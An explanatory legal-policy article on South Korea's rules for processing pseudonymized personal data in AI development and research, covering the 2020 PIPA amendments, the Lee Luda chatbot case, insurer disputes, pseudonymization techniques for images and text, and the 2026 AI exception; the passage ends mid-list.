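# South Korea's pseudonymized data rules for AI and research

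## What the 2020 amendments allow

The *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), or PIPA, is South Korea's general data protection law. It binds controllers, which are companies, public bodies and individuals that process data about living people (data subjects) as part of their work. Amendments in 2020 added a rule on pseudonymized data, which are personal data altered so that nobody can identify the data subject without additional information, such as a key. The rule lets controllers process such data without the data subject's consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the government body that enforces PIPA, has since applied the rule to AI development.

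The rule addresses a difficulty created by PIPA, which ties data to the purpose for which a controller collected them. A hospital that takes a blood test to treat a patient may use the result for treatment. Training a diagnostic program on ten years of results is a new purpose, which Article 18 allows only with separate consent or on some other legal basis, such as a provision in another statute or an imminent danger to someone's life. Most of the remaining exceptions are open only to public institutions, for things like criminal investigations and trials. So the hospital would usually have to find its former patients and ask them. These limits still apply to data that identify people, according to PIPC's press release *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026).

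### The reform and the regulator

The National Assembly passed the amendments on 9 January 2020, a little over a year after the first drafts appeared. They were promulgated on 4 February. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, they took effect on 5 August, together with changes to two related statutes, one on online services and one on credit information.

Before the 2020 amendments, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety and the Korea Communications Commission handled most of the supervision of data protection. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) already existed but did only part of the work, as lawyers at Bae, Kim & Lee explained in Chambers' *Korea's data privacy laws amended, paving way for big data services* (2020). The amendments moved the other two bodies' supervisory functions to the PIPC and made it a central government agency under the Prime Minister, with a duty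 to act independently. Its nine commissioners serve three-year terms. The PIPC investigates violations, orders controllers to stop them, imposes financial penalties and can refer suspected crimes to investigators.

It also interprets the law and writes guidelines. It published the first set on pseudonymized data on 24 September 2020, seven weeks after the amendments took effect. Such guidelines are not legally binding, but lawyers at Kim & Chang write in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) that regulators' guidance works in practice as the standard for enforcement. This guidance matters a good deal to AI developers because the statutory rules on pseudonymized data fill only a few short articles, none of which mentions AI.

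The drafters modeled parts of the reform on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Chambers traces a companion rule to the GDPR that allows data use without new consent within a scope "reasonably related" to the original purpose. It also links the PIPC's new independence to South Korea's hope for an EU decision that would ease data transfers from Europe.

### Personal, pseudonymized and anonymous data

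Everything else in the rule depends on which of three categories a piece of data falls into.

PIPA defines personal data as information about a living individual that identifies that person, such as a name, a photograph or a state-issued resident registration number. Information that doesn't identify anyone by itself also counts if someone could easily combine it with other information to identify the person. Whether the combination is "easy" depends on the time, cost and technology required, and on how likely it is that anyone could obtain the other information.

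Pseudonymizing personal data means deleting part of it, or replacing some or all of it, so that it no longer identifies an individual without additional information. That additional information is anything that would link the data back to a person, typically a table that matches codes to people. Pseudonymized data is still legally personal data, so PIPA applies to it except where the law expressly exempts it.

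Anonymous data can no longer identify anyone, even when combined with other information, taking reasonable account of time, cost and technology. Article 58-2 exempts them from PIPA, so the statute does not restrict what a controller does with them.

An invented hospital record shows the difference:

| Form | Content |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Kim Min-ji, born 14 May 1983, patient no. 20481177, Mapo-gu, Seoul. Type 2 diabetes. Admitted 3 March 2025. Long-term blood sugar 8.4% |
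| Pseudonymized data | Code 7F3A91, woman, born 1983, Seoul. Type 2 diabetes. Admitted March 2025. Long-term blood sugar 8.4% |
| Additional information, stored elsewhere | 7F3A91 = patient no. 20481177 |
| Anonymous data | 1,312 women in their forties with type 2 diabetes, admitted in Seoul in 2025. Average long-term blood sugar 7.9% |

The pseudonymized version still has one row per patient, so a researcher or a machine-learning model can use the relationships between age, diagnosis and test result in individual patients. The totals in the anonymous version lose this information, though anonymous data need not be totals. Under Article 3, a controller should nonetheless try to work with anonymous data where they serve the purpose, and with pseudonymized data where they do not.

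The line between pseudonymized and anonymous data is less clear than it looks in the table. Hashing, for example, uses a mathematical function to turn a name or number into a fixed string of characters. According to Chambers, many hashed records would count as pseudonymized, but some might count as anonymous, depending on the circumstances. The credit information statute lets a financial company ask its regulator to confirm that data are anonymous. The 2020 text of PIPA does not expressly provide such a route, so a controller that classes its data as anonymous does so at its own risk.

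### What a controller may do

Article 28-2 allows a controller to process pseudonymized data without consent for statistical purposes, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. The English translation ends this list with "etc.", which seems to leave room for other purposes, though Chambers names only these three. Article 2 defines "scientific research" to include technological development and privately funded research, but how far this covers commercial AI is disputed.

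Under PIPA, "processing" covers storing, editing, searching, using and sharing data. The hospital in the example could therefore train a model itself or give the pseudonymized records to a university or a company, provided the purpose is permitted. If it shares the records, Article 28-2 forbids it to include anything that could be used to identify an individual, so it cannot share the table of codes. Medical records may also fall under the Medical Service Act and other health laws, which can restrict their use further.

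A separate rule applies when two controllers want to join their data. Suppose that the hospital has diabetes records and a pharmacy chain has records of what its customers bought. Each set may be harmless alone, while a row that holds both a diagnosis and two years of purchases could point to one person. Article 28-3 therefore reserves the joining of different controllers' pseudonymized data to specialized institutions, which the PIPC or the responsible ministry designates. These need at least three qualified full-time staff, secure facilities and sufficient funds, and a designation lasts three years unless the authority renews it. The procedure runs as follows:

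1. The hospital and the pharmacy chain apply to a designated institution. They submit papers on who they are, what data they want to combine and for what purpose.
2. The institution joins the two sets and has to make sure that the result identifies nobody. The PIPC can have the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a public body, help with this.
3. If the applicants want to take the combined data away, they first process them again in a secured space at the institution, so that what leaves is either pseudonymized or anonymous.
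4. A review committee at the institution decides on the release. It checks that the data relate to the stated purpose, that they identify nobody and that the applicants have a security plan.
5. After release the applicants may use the data for the purpose for which they applied. The ordinary safety rules for pseudonymized data continue to bind them, as Shin & Kim's *Korea's PIPC releases comprehensive guidelines on processing pseudonymized data* notes.

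The institution may charge the applicants for its costs. Article 28-3 concerns data from different controllers, so a hospital that joins two of its own tables does not need to follow this procedure.

### Safeguards and penalties

Article 28-4 requires technical, administrative and physical security. Above all, the controller must store the additional information separately from the pseudonymized data and destroy any additional information it does not need. Different people should have access to the two sets of data, though a very small business that cannot afford a second employee may instead limit and record access. The controller must also keep a record of the purpose, the items of data it pseudonymized, how it used them and who received them, for at least three years after it destroys the data.

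Article 28-5 prohibits anyone from processing pseudonymized data to identify an individual. If someone is identified by accident, for instance because an analyst recognizes an unusual case, the controller must immediately stop processing the information, and retrieve and destroy it.

The penalties in PIPA as amended in March 2023 vary widely:

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Using pseudonymized data, or giving them to others, in breach of Article 28-2 | Five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won |
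| Processing pseudonymized data in order to identify someone | Five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won; also a surcharge of 3% of the controller's sales |
| Combining different controllers' data without a designation, or taking combined data out without approval | Five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won |
| Poor security, including failure to store the additional information separately | Administrative fine of 30 million won |
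| Failure to stop, retrieve and destroy after an accidental identification | Administrative fine of 30 million won |
| Failure to keep the required records | Administrative fine of 10 million won |

The surcharge is the only sum here big enough to hurt a large company. It is a percentage of total sales, excluding sales unrelated to the violation. Under the first row, a company that trains a model on pseudonymized data may have committed a crime if its work turns out not to be "scientific research".

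### Rights that do not apply

Article 28-7 exempts data that a controller processes under these rules from several provisions. The patient in the example cannot demand to see her pseudonymized record, have it corrected or erased, or have it sent to another organization. She also loses the right to suspend processing, which Article 37 otherwise gives every data subject. The hospital does not have to tell her where the data came from or send her the periodic notices of use that large controllers must send their users. If it sells its business, it can transfer the pseudonymized data without telling her. It is also exempt from the usual duty to notify data subjects of a leak.

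This applies only to the pseudonymized copy. The original record, which includes the person's name, is ordinary personal data, and the person has the usual rights over it. Civil society groups object to the loss of rights over the copy, especially the loss of any way to refuse.

### Later changes

The rules have changed fairly little since 2020. The March 2023 amendment let controllers set a processing period for pseudonymized data, and the end of that period is now one of the events that require them to destroy the data. The amendment also deleted Article 28-6, and the surcharge for deliberate re-identification is now in Article 64-2 with those for other violations. This fitted the wider aim of the 2023 reform, which Shin & Kim's *개인정보 보호법 제2차 개정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2023) describes as relying less on criminal punishment and more on financial sanctions. The Personal Information Protection Commission's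 official list of contents (2025) shows the other articles, 28-2 to 28-5 and 28-7, still in place in April 2025.

In February 2026 the National Assembly raised the maximum surcharge to 10% of sales for a controller that commits a violation intentionally or through gross negligence, and either received a surcharge within the previous three years or affected at least 10 million people. The higher rate can also apply to a leak that results from ignoring a PIPC order. Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026) lists these conditions without singling out pseudonymized data. But deliberate re-identification is a ground for a surcharge, so a repeat offender could face the higher rate. The change took effect on 11 September 2026, according to Yulchon's *Amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act, Its Enforcement Decree* (2026).

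The National Assembly made a larger change on 20 August 2026, when it passed the AI exception. If the PIPC approves, controllers will be able to use lawfully collected personal data for AI development without pseudonymizing them. The exception takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to a Segye Ilbo article by 박 (2026), *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*. It has its own section of PIPA, Articles 28-12 to 28-15, and leaves the pseudonymized data rule in place. Applicants must show that the technology would be difficult to develop with pseudonymized or anonymous data, according to BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026).

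## Whether commercial AI development counts as scientific research

Article 2 of PIPA defines scientific research as "research that applies scientific methods", in the English translation from the Office of the US Trade Representative. It gives four examples: fundamental research, applied research, privately funded research, and technological development and demonstration. The definition is partly circular because it doesn't explain "research". It doesn't require researchers to work at a university or publish anything, and the work can qualify even if it benefits only the company that paid for it.

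The legislators intended this breadth. Lee & Ko, a Seoul law firm, quotes the stated reasons for the amendment, which count "commercial purposes such as the development of data-based, innovative technology, products, and services" as scientific research. The PIPC has also read the term broadly. By mid-2021 it had decided that insurers' use of pseudonymized health data to develop new insurance products was scientific research, as Oh reported in *Medical Data Firmly Locked... Private Sector Utilization Remains Stalled*. Developing a machine-learning model is closer to conventional scientific research than developing an insurance policy, so the PIPC would find it hard to argue that it doesn't qualify.

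### The argument that commercial training qualifies

The case for AI companies has four premises:

1. Article 28-2 allows scientific research on pseudonymized data without consent, and it draws no line between companies and universities.
2. Scientific research includes technological development, provided the developer applies scientific methods.
3. Training a model is technological development of this kind. Developers train on one part of the data, measure the model's errors on another part, change something and measure again.
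4. A profit motive does not disqualify the work, because the definition includes privately funded research and the legislators had commercial products in mind.

If all four hold, a company may train a commercial model on pseudonymized data without asking the people concerned.

The first two premises come almost directly from the statute, but the fourth depends heavily on the legislators' stated reasons. "Privately funded" only describes who pays, and a drug company can fund a study that anyone may read. The legislators' reasons extend the exemption to work that a company keeps to itself, but they are not part of the statute, and a court could give them less weight than the PIPC does.

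The third premise fits a team that builds a tumor detector and counts how many tumors the model misses. It fits much less well when a company copies customer records into a database that its product uses to answer questions, because nobody is testing anything at that point. The argument also covers only development, so a company that wants to keep using the data while it runs the finished service needs a further premise.

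### Open Net's objection

Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, criticized the definition in April 2020, four months before the amendments took effect. Its *Current Adoption of Pseudonymized Data Does Not Meet GDPR Standard* (2020) argues that a public purpose can justify processing people's data without their consent, because researchers share their results and society as a whole benefits. Open Net considers pseudonymization only a safety measure, not a justification. PIPA does not require such sharing, so a company can divert personal data to research that benefits only itself. Open Net therefore wanted the law to require researchers to publish and share their results.

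Its main evidence was Recital 159 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles. The recital gives the same four examples of research as PIPA. Unlike PIPA, it also refers to the European Research Area, an EU goal under which researchers and scientific knowledge circulate freely.

The best reply uses the same recital, which calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research and expressly includes privately funded work. The treaty article behind the European Research Area, which Open Net also quotes, has the further aim of making European industry more competitive. The recital mentions publication only to call for special conditions on publishing *personal data*, which restricts researchers but doesn't require them to release their findings. A company can also benefit the public without publishing anything, since patients gain from a good tumor detector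 even if its maker never explains how it works.

This reply addresses Open Net's reading of European law better than it addresses the underlying complaint. A broad definition of research has different consequences in the two systems. Min writes in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* that in the EU, the main question for a company training a model is whether it has a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest, and that pseudonymization helps it make that case. In South Korea, pseudonymization is itself part of what makes the new use lawful. South Korea therefore relies heavily on the definition of research to exclude unsuitable projects, and that definition is not very selective.

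The later bills for the AI exception were stricter. They required that the purpose be to promote the public or social interest, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's study *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025). Open Net had wanted a similar condition in 2020, though the bills applied it to data that still identify people.

### The Lee Luda decision

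The first AI company the PIPC sanctioned was Scatter Lab, which developed the chatbot Lee Luda. Lee Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and drew more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month. Users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and the PIPC opened an investigation on 12 January 2021.

Scatter Lab took its data from two older apps, Text At and Science of Love, which had collected users' private conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. It trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database from which the chatbot, Lee Luda, selected its replies, so its users could receive word-for-word copies of what those women had written in private.

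On 28 April 2021 the PIPC found eight violations. The older apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated users as having agreed to this when they logged in. The PIPC rejected that as consent because users could not have expected a chatbot like Lee Luda from those words. It held that training and operating the chatbot both went beyond the purpose for which Scatter Lab had collected the messages, according to *South Korea*, an account of the case by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. The PIPC also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without parental consent and had failed to destroy former users' data.

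The sanctions came to 103.3 million won, or about $93,000. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, this was made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and 47.8 million won in administrative fines. That is roughly 170 won for each person whose messages the company used.

The PIPC's finding on training is of limited use in deciding whether commercial AI development counts as research, because it rested on consent. Messages that still contain names and phone numbers are not pseudonymized, so the exemption could not have covered them, whatever the purpose. Park (2021) argues in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* that the exemption does allow companies to pseudonymize data for new services, but warns that finding every personal detail in free text is very hard in practice.

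The pseudonymized data rule did apply to material Scatter Lab had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company posted AI models there along with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. The sentences contained 22 given names, 34 place names at the level of a district or neighborhood, and details of the speakers' gender and relationships. The PIPC treated them as pseudonymized data and found that Scatter Lab had breached Article 28-2 by giving the public information that could identify people. Posting a model for others to use is close to the sharing that Open Net wanted from researchers. A publication requirement would therefore need to separate results from the data behind them, which Scatter Lab did not do.

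The PIPC did not have to decide this question, but a court later did when users sued Scatter Lab. The company argued that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research. The Seoul Eastern District Court rejected both arguments on 12 June 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. It awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per affected user, and the company appealed, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

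The ruling is a warning to companies that rely on the PIPC's broad reading, but it isn't a clear precedent against commercial training. It came from a court of first instance, and the finding on pseudonymization was enough by itself to defeat the defense. A developer that had properly pseudonymized its data would have a better case on the research point.

### The insurers' requests

Private insurers asked for data that were already pseudonymized, so the dispute over their requests was mainly about the purpose for which they would use the data. Two public bodies held the data: the Health Insurance Review & Assessment Service (HIRA), which reviews medical claims, and the National Health Insurance Service (NHIS), which runs the compulsory public insurance scheme. Together they have records on the treatment, checkups and premiums of nearly the whole population.

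HIRA supplied data to insurers until 2017, when National Assembly criticism of commercial use led to a complete ban. It remained cautious in 2020 and refused data to a company that was building an AI system to check insurance claims. HIRA told the company that research on pseudonymized data was acceptable but insurance-related use was not, according to Asia Economy's *Medical Information Sharing Blocked for Insurers*. The company said it could not tell whether its system's decisions were correct without the data.

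A year later, HIRA had changed its position and read "scientific research" to include industrial research, such as the development of new products and services. *Authorities to Promote Mutual Cooperation between Insurance and Health Care Industries* (2021), an announcement from the FSC, the country's financial regulator, records that six insurers gained approval on 8 July 2021. Park reported in *Health Insurance Union* that they were Samsung Life, KB Life, Hanwha Life, Meritz Fire & Marine, Samsung Fire & Marine and KB Insurance.

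The NHIS refused five insurers' requests for data within about two months. It found that their plans fell short of the standards of scientific research and asked for more data than necessary, since the companies had already obtained disease rates through information requests. Its review committee also worried that insurers would interpret the data however they liked, and wanted outside verification, such as submission to academic journals. In *The Era of the Three Data Laws*, a column critical of the decision, Oh objected that such verification would force companies to reveal trade secrets, and that an industry institute and the financial supervisor already check the rates behind new insurance products. Those checks partly address the committee's worry about careless analysis, but they don't share the findings with other researchers.

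Hanwha Life applied again in early 2022 with a research plan written with doctors. The NHIS spent much of that year looking for a compromise, and in October it produced draft guidelines for private insurers. Under the draft, the NHIS would refuse research that disadvantaged particular groups, join projects alongside academics, and require its own consent before an insurer used the results. At a public forum on the draft in May 2023, Hanwha Life manager Moon Byung-jun said the company wanted to design policies for people whose medical history now keeps them from getting cover. Only statistical results would leave the NHIS, after review, so no insurer could identify a person and turn them away.

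Kim Myung-hee of the National Medical Center replied that discounts for low-risk customers mean exclusion or higher premiums for others, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Life Requests Public Health Insurance Medical Data*. Kim also accused the insurers of free-riding on publicly funded data. Moon's safeguard does not really address the point about premiums. An insurer can learn from pseudonymized records that people with a certain history cost more, and then charge every such applicant more without knowing whose records it used. Pseudonymization does not prevent this kind of harm but a test of purpose might, so the insurance dispute supports Open Net to that extent.

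The compromise did not last. In October 2024 the NHIS president, Jung Ki-seok, told the National Assembly that pseudonymized data would not go to the private sector unless circumstances changed (Asia Economy, *NHIS President*, 2024). Insurers had complained that drug companies and research institutes already received such data and that insurers alone faced a stricter standard (Asia Economy, *Insurance Companies Eagerly Awaiting 'Public Healthcare Data Utilization'*).

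HIRA's reading of the definition is the better one, because PIPA does not require results to be submitted to a journal and the PIPC had already accepted insurance products as research. But Article 28-2 only permits a controller to process pseudonymized data. It does not oblige anyone to share them, so a cautious holder can set stricter conditions than the statute does. An AI company that trains on its own customers' data does not need another holder's approval.

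### Purpose and retention since March 2026

The PIPC's guidelines of 31 March 2026 moved the rule closer to the way AI companies work. Previously, a controller had to set a specific purpose and processing period at the outset. To use the data for a related purpose, it had to repeat the pseudonymization and review, and it was supposed to destroy the data once it had achieved the purpose. In health care, data was usually used for six months to a year and then destroyed, according to Shin & Kim's *국립암센터, 「보건의료분야 개인정보 안심구역」 운영 안내* (2024). Special secure zones, including one that the National Cancer Center opened in July 2024, let researchers keep data for five years or more and reuse it.

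A controller can now register an "expandable" purpose. In the PIPC's example, a developer plans to predict cancer from medical images and lists the diagnosis of similar diseases as a possible extension. Reviewers approve both together, so the developer can later extend the work to similar diseases without a new procedure. Processing can continue for as long as developing and operating the AI service requires. According to PPC Land (2026), an extension counts as low-risk, and the responsible staff member can simply confirm it. The PIPC explained that practitioners had found the old rules suited to one-off research projects but not to the continuous improvement of commercial AI.

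Some of this has a good technical justification. A model that reads images from one generation of scanners may do worse on images from the next. To find out why, its developer may need the old images to retrain the model and compare versions. Each round of retraining and testing is technological development in the same sense as the first. Extending the work to similar diseases is also a modest step, although reviewers have to judge the second project before anyone has designed it.

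Operating an AI service is much harder to describe as research than developing one. Article 2 includes development and demonstration among its examples, but selling a finished service for ten years doesn't fit either category. A research project normally ends when the researchers have their answer, whereas a successful service may run for as long as it makes money. If the processing period lasts that long too, the duty to destroy the data when it ends loses most of its effect. The PIPC could have met the technical need more narrowly by letting companies keep data only while they were retraining or testing a model. As worded, the period could also cover something like Lee Luda's reply database, which the chatbot needed to run but which involved no research once it was in place.

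Companies that are unsure whether a planned use is permitted can ask the PIPC. Under a pilot scheme that began in November 2025, it replies within 30 days on whether the use would lead to administrative action, and it refrains from sanctions if it has cleared the use and circumstances stay the same, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Commission Eases Pseudonymized Data Regulations to Advance AI Development*. This assurance covers only the PIPC's own sanctions, so data subjects can still sue, as Scatter Lab's users did, and a court may interpret "scientific research" more narrowly than the PIPC does.

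Some institutions have kept the older limits despite the new guidelines. Seoul National University Hospital revised its policy two weeks after the guidelines came out, but researchers may still use pseudonymized data only during the approved research period, except where bioethics law and similar rules provide for longer storage and use (서울대학교병원, *가명정보처리방침 신구대비표*, 2026).

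## How images, video, audio and text are pseudonymized

A controller must have a permitted purpose and properly pseudonymize the data. The PIPC's guidelines divide pseudonymization work into five stages, which PPC Land lists as preliminary preparation, risk review, pseudonymization, adequacy review and secure management. The controller first decides why it needs the data and which parts to use. It then looks for anything that could identify people, alters the data, has someone check the result, and controls who can use the data afterwards.

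Pseudonymizing a table is fairly mechanical because every row has the same columns, so a controller can decide once what to do with each column. Faces in a street video aren't stored in a fixed field, so the controller has to find them first.

### Why the rules for tables did not fit

The PIPC revised its guidelines on 28 April 2022 to clarify how to process pseudonymized data, according to Shin & Kim, but they still covered only data in tables. Companies that wanted to train models on photographs or recorded calls had to guess how much alteration was enough.

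In a client note, the law firm Yoon & Yang (2024) describes several difficulties. Whether a picture identifies someone depends on why and where people use it. No existing tool finds every personal detail in images or video. As AI gets better at restoring altered data, an attacker may be able to identify someone from the altered file alone. The restrictions on combining data sets don't prevent this, because the attacker needs no second data set.

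In early February 2024 the PIPC added standards for unstructured data, along with a risk checklist and seven example projects. The PIPC's *Guidelines* page lists an English version dated 14 November 2024. The techniques below come from Shin & Kim's summary of the revision, and the last column is illustrative.

| Data | Techniques | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Filters such as blurring; encryption; synthetic faces; inpainting, which fills a removed area with invented background | A tattoo or a name badge |
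| Audio | Altering the voice or converting it into another one; transcribing the recording and treating it as text | A caller who mentions their employer |
| Text | Deleting or masking by fixed rules; searching for patterns; AI detection; turning the text into a table | "The only dentist on the island" |

A pattern search finds phone numbers easily because they follow a similar format. Names and descriptions are much harder to find. For example, the chat messages Scatter Lab published still contained given names.

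Because the tools are imperfect, the PIPC recommends that controllers keep evidence that their chosen technique is suitable and reliable, and that they inspect the output themselves. The adequacy reviewers should then check both. When a project needs details that identify people, the controller may keep them if it pseudonymizes the rest more heavily, controls access rights, restricts software that people could misuse to identify someone, and requires a security pledge, according to IAPP's *PIPC revises pseudonymized information processing guidelines*.

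### A worked example: facial fractures

One of the PIPC's seven example projects is an AI system that diagnoses facial bone fractures from medical images. Suppose a hospital wants to build such a system from 20,000 CT scans. The hospital and its choices are invented, but the steps follow the 2024 guidelines.

1. **Preliminary preparation.** Each file contains a stack of X-ray slices and a header with the patient's name, birth date, patient number and scan date. The developers need the slices, the diagnosis, and each patient's sex and rough age. The hospital decides to leave out everything else.
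2. **Risk review.** The header obviously identifies the patient, and some scanners also print the name in a corner of the picture. The slices are a more awkward problem. Software can stack them and rebuild the surface of the face, which a neighbor might recognize or a stranger might match to a photo on social media.
3. **Pseudonymization.** The hospital replaces the patient number with a code, deletes the rest of the header, blacks out printed text and puts ages into ten-year bands. For a brain tumor project it could also cut the face out of the scan. Here the model has to learn from the cheekbones, nose and eye sockets, and swelling in the skin above them may help it find a fracture. The face has to stay.
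4. **Adequacy review.** A committee checks the purpose, the risk review and the altered scans, as well as the evidence that the tools work. The PIPC considers it desirable for outside experts to make up at least half of this committee.
5. **Secure management.** The developers work on the hospital's own computers, under named accounts. They cannot install face-reconstruction or face-recognition software or copy scans to another machine, and they sign a pledge not to identify anyone. Once the model is in use, the hospital keeps watching for signs that its output could expose a patient.

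Even with these controls, the hospital's computers still hold 20,000 recoverable faces. The controls reduce the number of people who could try to identify a patient, and they remove the convenient tools for doing so. They provide very little protection if someone takes a copy of the data out of the hospital.

The PIPC's approach also has a legal weakness. It lets security around the data make up for identifying details in the data, which is sensible risk management but fits PIPA's definition of pseudonymized data rather loosely, because a face can identify someone without any additional information. A court could well read the definition more strictly. The example projects wouldn't settle the matter, since Shin & Kim notes that they are for reference only.

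Yang (2024), writing for Korean dentists, pointed out that research with highly pseudonymized images has limits. Yang wanted dentists to know the privacy rules better and the government to relax them as technology develops.

### The 2026 risk levels

Before its next revision, the PIPC surveyed 50 AI companies and all 1,441 public institutions, interviewed practitioners in depth and set up several task forces. PPC Land reports that under the old system, reviewers in the same institution could reach different conclusions about identical cases, staff filled in every form because they didn't know which were mandatory, and some organizations gave up on pseudonymized data entirely. Only about 2% of public institutions had ever provided any pseudonymized data, and getting from provision to combination took 310 days on average, according to Asia Economy.

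The revised guidelines of 31 March 2026 sort projects into three risk levels based on who uses the data and where. MLex's *South Korea releases updated data pseudonymization guidelines* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted revised guidelines on processing of pseudonymised information* summarize the scheme.

| Risk | Who uses the data, and where | Review | Paperwork |
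|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The controller itself | The responsible staff member | Only strictly necessary forms |
| Medium | Another organization, in an environment the controller still controls | At least two people, in writing or online | Some forms optional |
| High | Another organization, outside the controller's control | At least three people including an outside expert, normally in person | All forms |

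The PIPC also cut the number of forms from 24 to 10 and moved the technical material into a separate volume, because front-line staff rarely consulted the old document. The same revision introduced the looser rules on purpose and retention.

The risk levels make decisions more predictable, and they correctly treat an outside company with its own copy of the CT scans as a bigger danger than the hospital's developers. But they take little account of what the data contain. If the hospital builds the model itself, the project is low-risk by default, and one staff member can approve the use of scans from which 20,000 faces could be recovered. A spreadsheet of appointment times would get the same review. Under the 2024 guidelines, a committee with outside experts would have reviewed the scans. The PIPC lets organizations adjust the level to the circumstances, so the hospital may raise it, but organizations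 may also lower it.

This matters more because the PIPC expects many newcomers. It wants more than half of public institutions to have provided pseudonymized data by 2027, and it wants to cut the 310 days to under 100. If the percentages refer to the 1,441 institutions in the survey, meeting the first target would raise the number with any experience from about 30 to more than 700.

### Sampling and rare values

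Controllers used to have to check every image or frame for identifying details that the software had missed. At two seconds per frame, a million frames would take one person about 14 working weeks. The PIPC had already allowed sampling in its special secure zones, according to its July 2024 press release on the National Cancer Center. The 2026 guidelines also let reviewers on ordinary projects check selected segments, draw a statistical sample, or use expert judgment to focus on the riskiest material. High-risk projects should still get a full inspection where feasible.

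A random sample is good at estimating how common errors are, and much worse at finding all of them. As an illustration, suppose that 0.1% of a million frames still identify someone. That makes 1,000 frames. Each randomly chosen frame has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no bad frame at all is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

The reviewers would therefore find nothing wrong more than a third of the time. They would need to check about 3,000 frames to bring that chance down to 5%. Even if they find a bad frame, they learn only that the software sometimes fails, and they still have to look for the other 999.

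Reviewers are less likely to catch errors if they watch whole clips instead of sampling individual frames. Suppose the million frames form 1,000 clips of 40 seconds each, and all the bad frames are in one clip because the blurring software lost track of a single pedestrian. Reviewers who watch ten clips chosen at random will miss the error 99% of the time, even though they have looked at 10,000 frames. The error would, however, expose one person rather than a thousand. Experts can do better if they know where the software tends to fail, such as in night footage or with faces in profile.

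The PIPC has also relaxed its approach to rare values, such as a patient aged 104 or a fracture that a hospital sees once in ten years. Controllers used to delete these routinely because they can easily identify a person. In December 2025, the PIPC announced that controllers could keep them if they add safeguards to the data and the processing environment. It reasons that unusual cases improve a model's performance and help prevent bias. For example, a model trained without very old patients may well misdiagnose them. Patients with unusual records therefore bear more of the privacy risk, but the data also matters most for them.

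### The AI exception

Some companies say that data is not good enough for their needs once it is pseudonymized, however flexibly this is done. According to Shin & Kim, they told legislators that models trained on altered video, audio and images are often inadequate. Bang Eun-ju (2026) of ZDNet Korea cites self-driving cars, which must learn from people's posture, the movement of vehicles, the spatial relations between them and the small actions of pedestrians.

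This argument is weaker than it first appears, because blurring a face leaves posture, movement and distance intact. Blurring does remove the direction of a pedestrian's gaze, which may show whether they have seen the car, but a synthetic face could preserve that. Companies have a better case when the model must learn the identifying feature itself, as with the facial bones or with a voice in a system that detects phone scams. A model trained only on blurred people may also do worse when its cameras capture unblurred ones.

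Until now, companies that needed unaltered recordings could apply to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends particular rules for a limited trial. Permission lasts two years, or four at most. Patent attorney 권 (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, describes two approvals from 6 May 2026. One let delivery robots use original video. The other let a trauma system record emergency patients, many of them unconscious, provided it de-identified the recordings and asked for consent afterwards. 권 accepts that these projects serve the public but points out that the patients and pedestrians did not ask to take part in an experiment.

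The PIPC proposed a permanent route in January 2025, in a plan that Shin & Kim's *『2025년 개인정보보호위원회 주요 정책 추진계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025) summarizes. Two legislators, one from each main party, introduced bills within the next two months. The National Assembly passed a merged version in August 2026.

In the version that the National Policy Committee approved in May, Article 28-12 lets a controller use lawfully collected personal data for AI development, including improvements to an existing system, if:

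- development is difficult with anonymous or pseudonymized data;
- the controller has the safeguards that the enforcement decree requires; and
- the project promotes the public interest, protects data subjects or others, or promotes social interests, with a markedly low risk of unfairly infringing anyone's rights.

The controller must meet all three conditions. The unofficial English version of the PIPC's press release puts an "or" between the difficulty of development and the public interest, which would make the exception much wider, but Bang also reports these as joint requirements. "Social interests" is still a broad phrase, and much of the exception's scope will depend on how the PIPC interprets it.

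If a project involves sensitive data or otherwise poses a high risk, the applicant first submits a risk assessment. A specialist committee then examines the application. The PIPC decides within 30 days, or within 15 if it has already handled a similar case, and can attach conditions. It must publish the applicant's name, the main details and a summary of any risk assessment, while the applicant must state the purpose and types of data in its privacy policy. The PIPC checks compliance periodically. It must restrict the processing if the applicant obtained approval by deception, breaks the conditions or fails to start within six months without good reason. It must also intervene if changed circumstances make the purpose clearly impossible to achieve.

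For approved projects, Article 28-15 sets aside a long list of ordinary rules:

- the limits on using data for new purposes and giving them to others (Articles 18 and 19);
- the duties to tell people where data came from and how the controller uses them (Articles 20 and 20-2);
- the restrictions on sensitive data, identification numbers and resident registration numbers (Articles 23 to 24-2);
- the restrictions on cameras (Articles 25 and 25-2); and
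- the rules on outsourcing processing abroad (Article 28-8).

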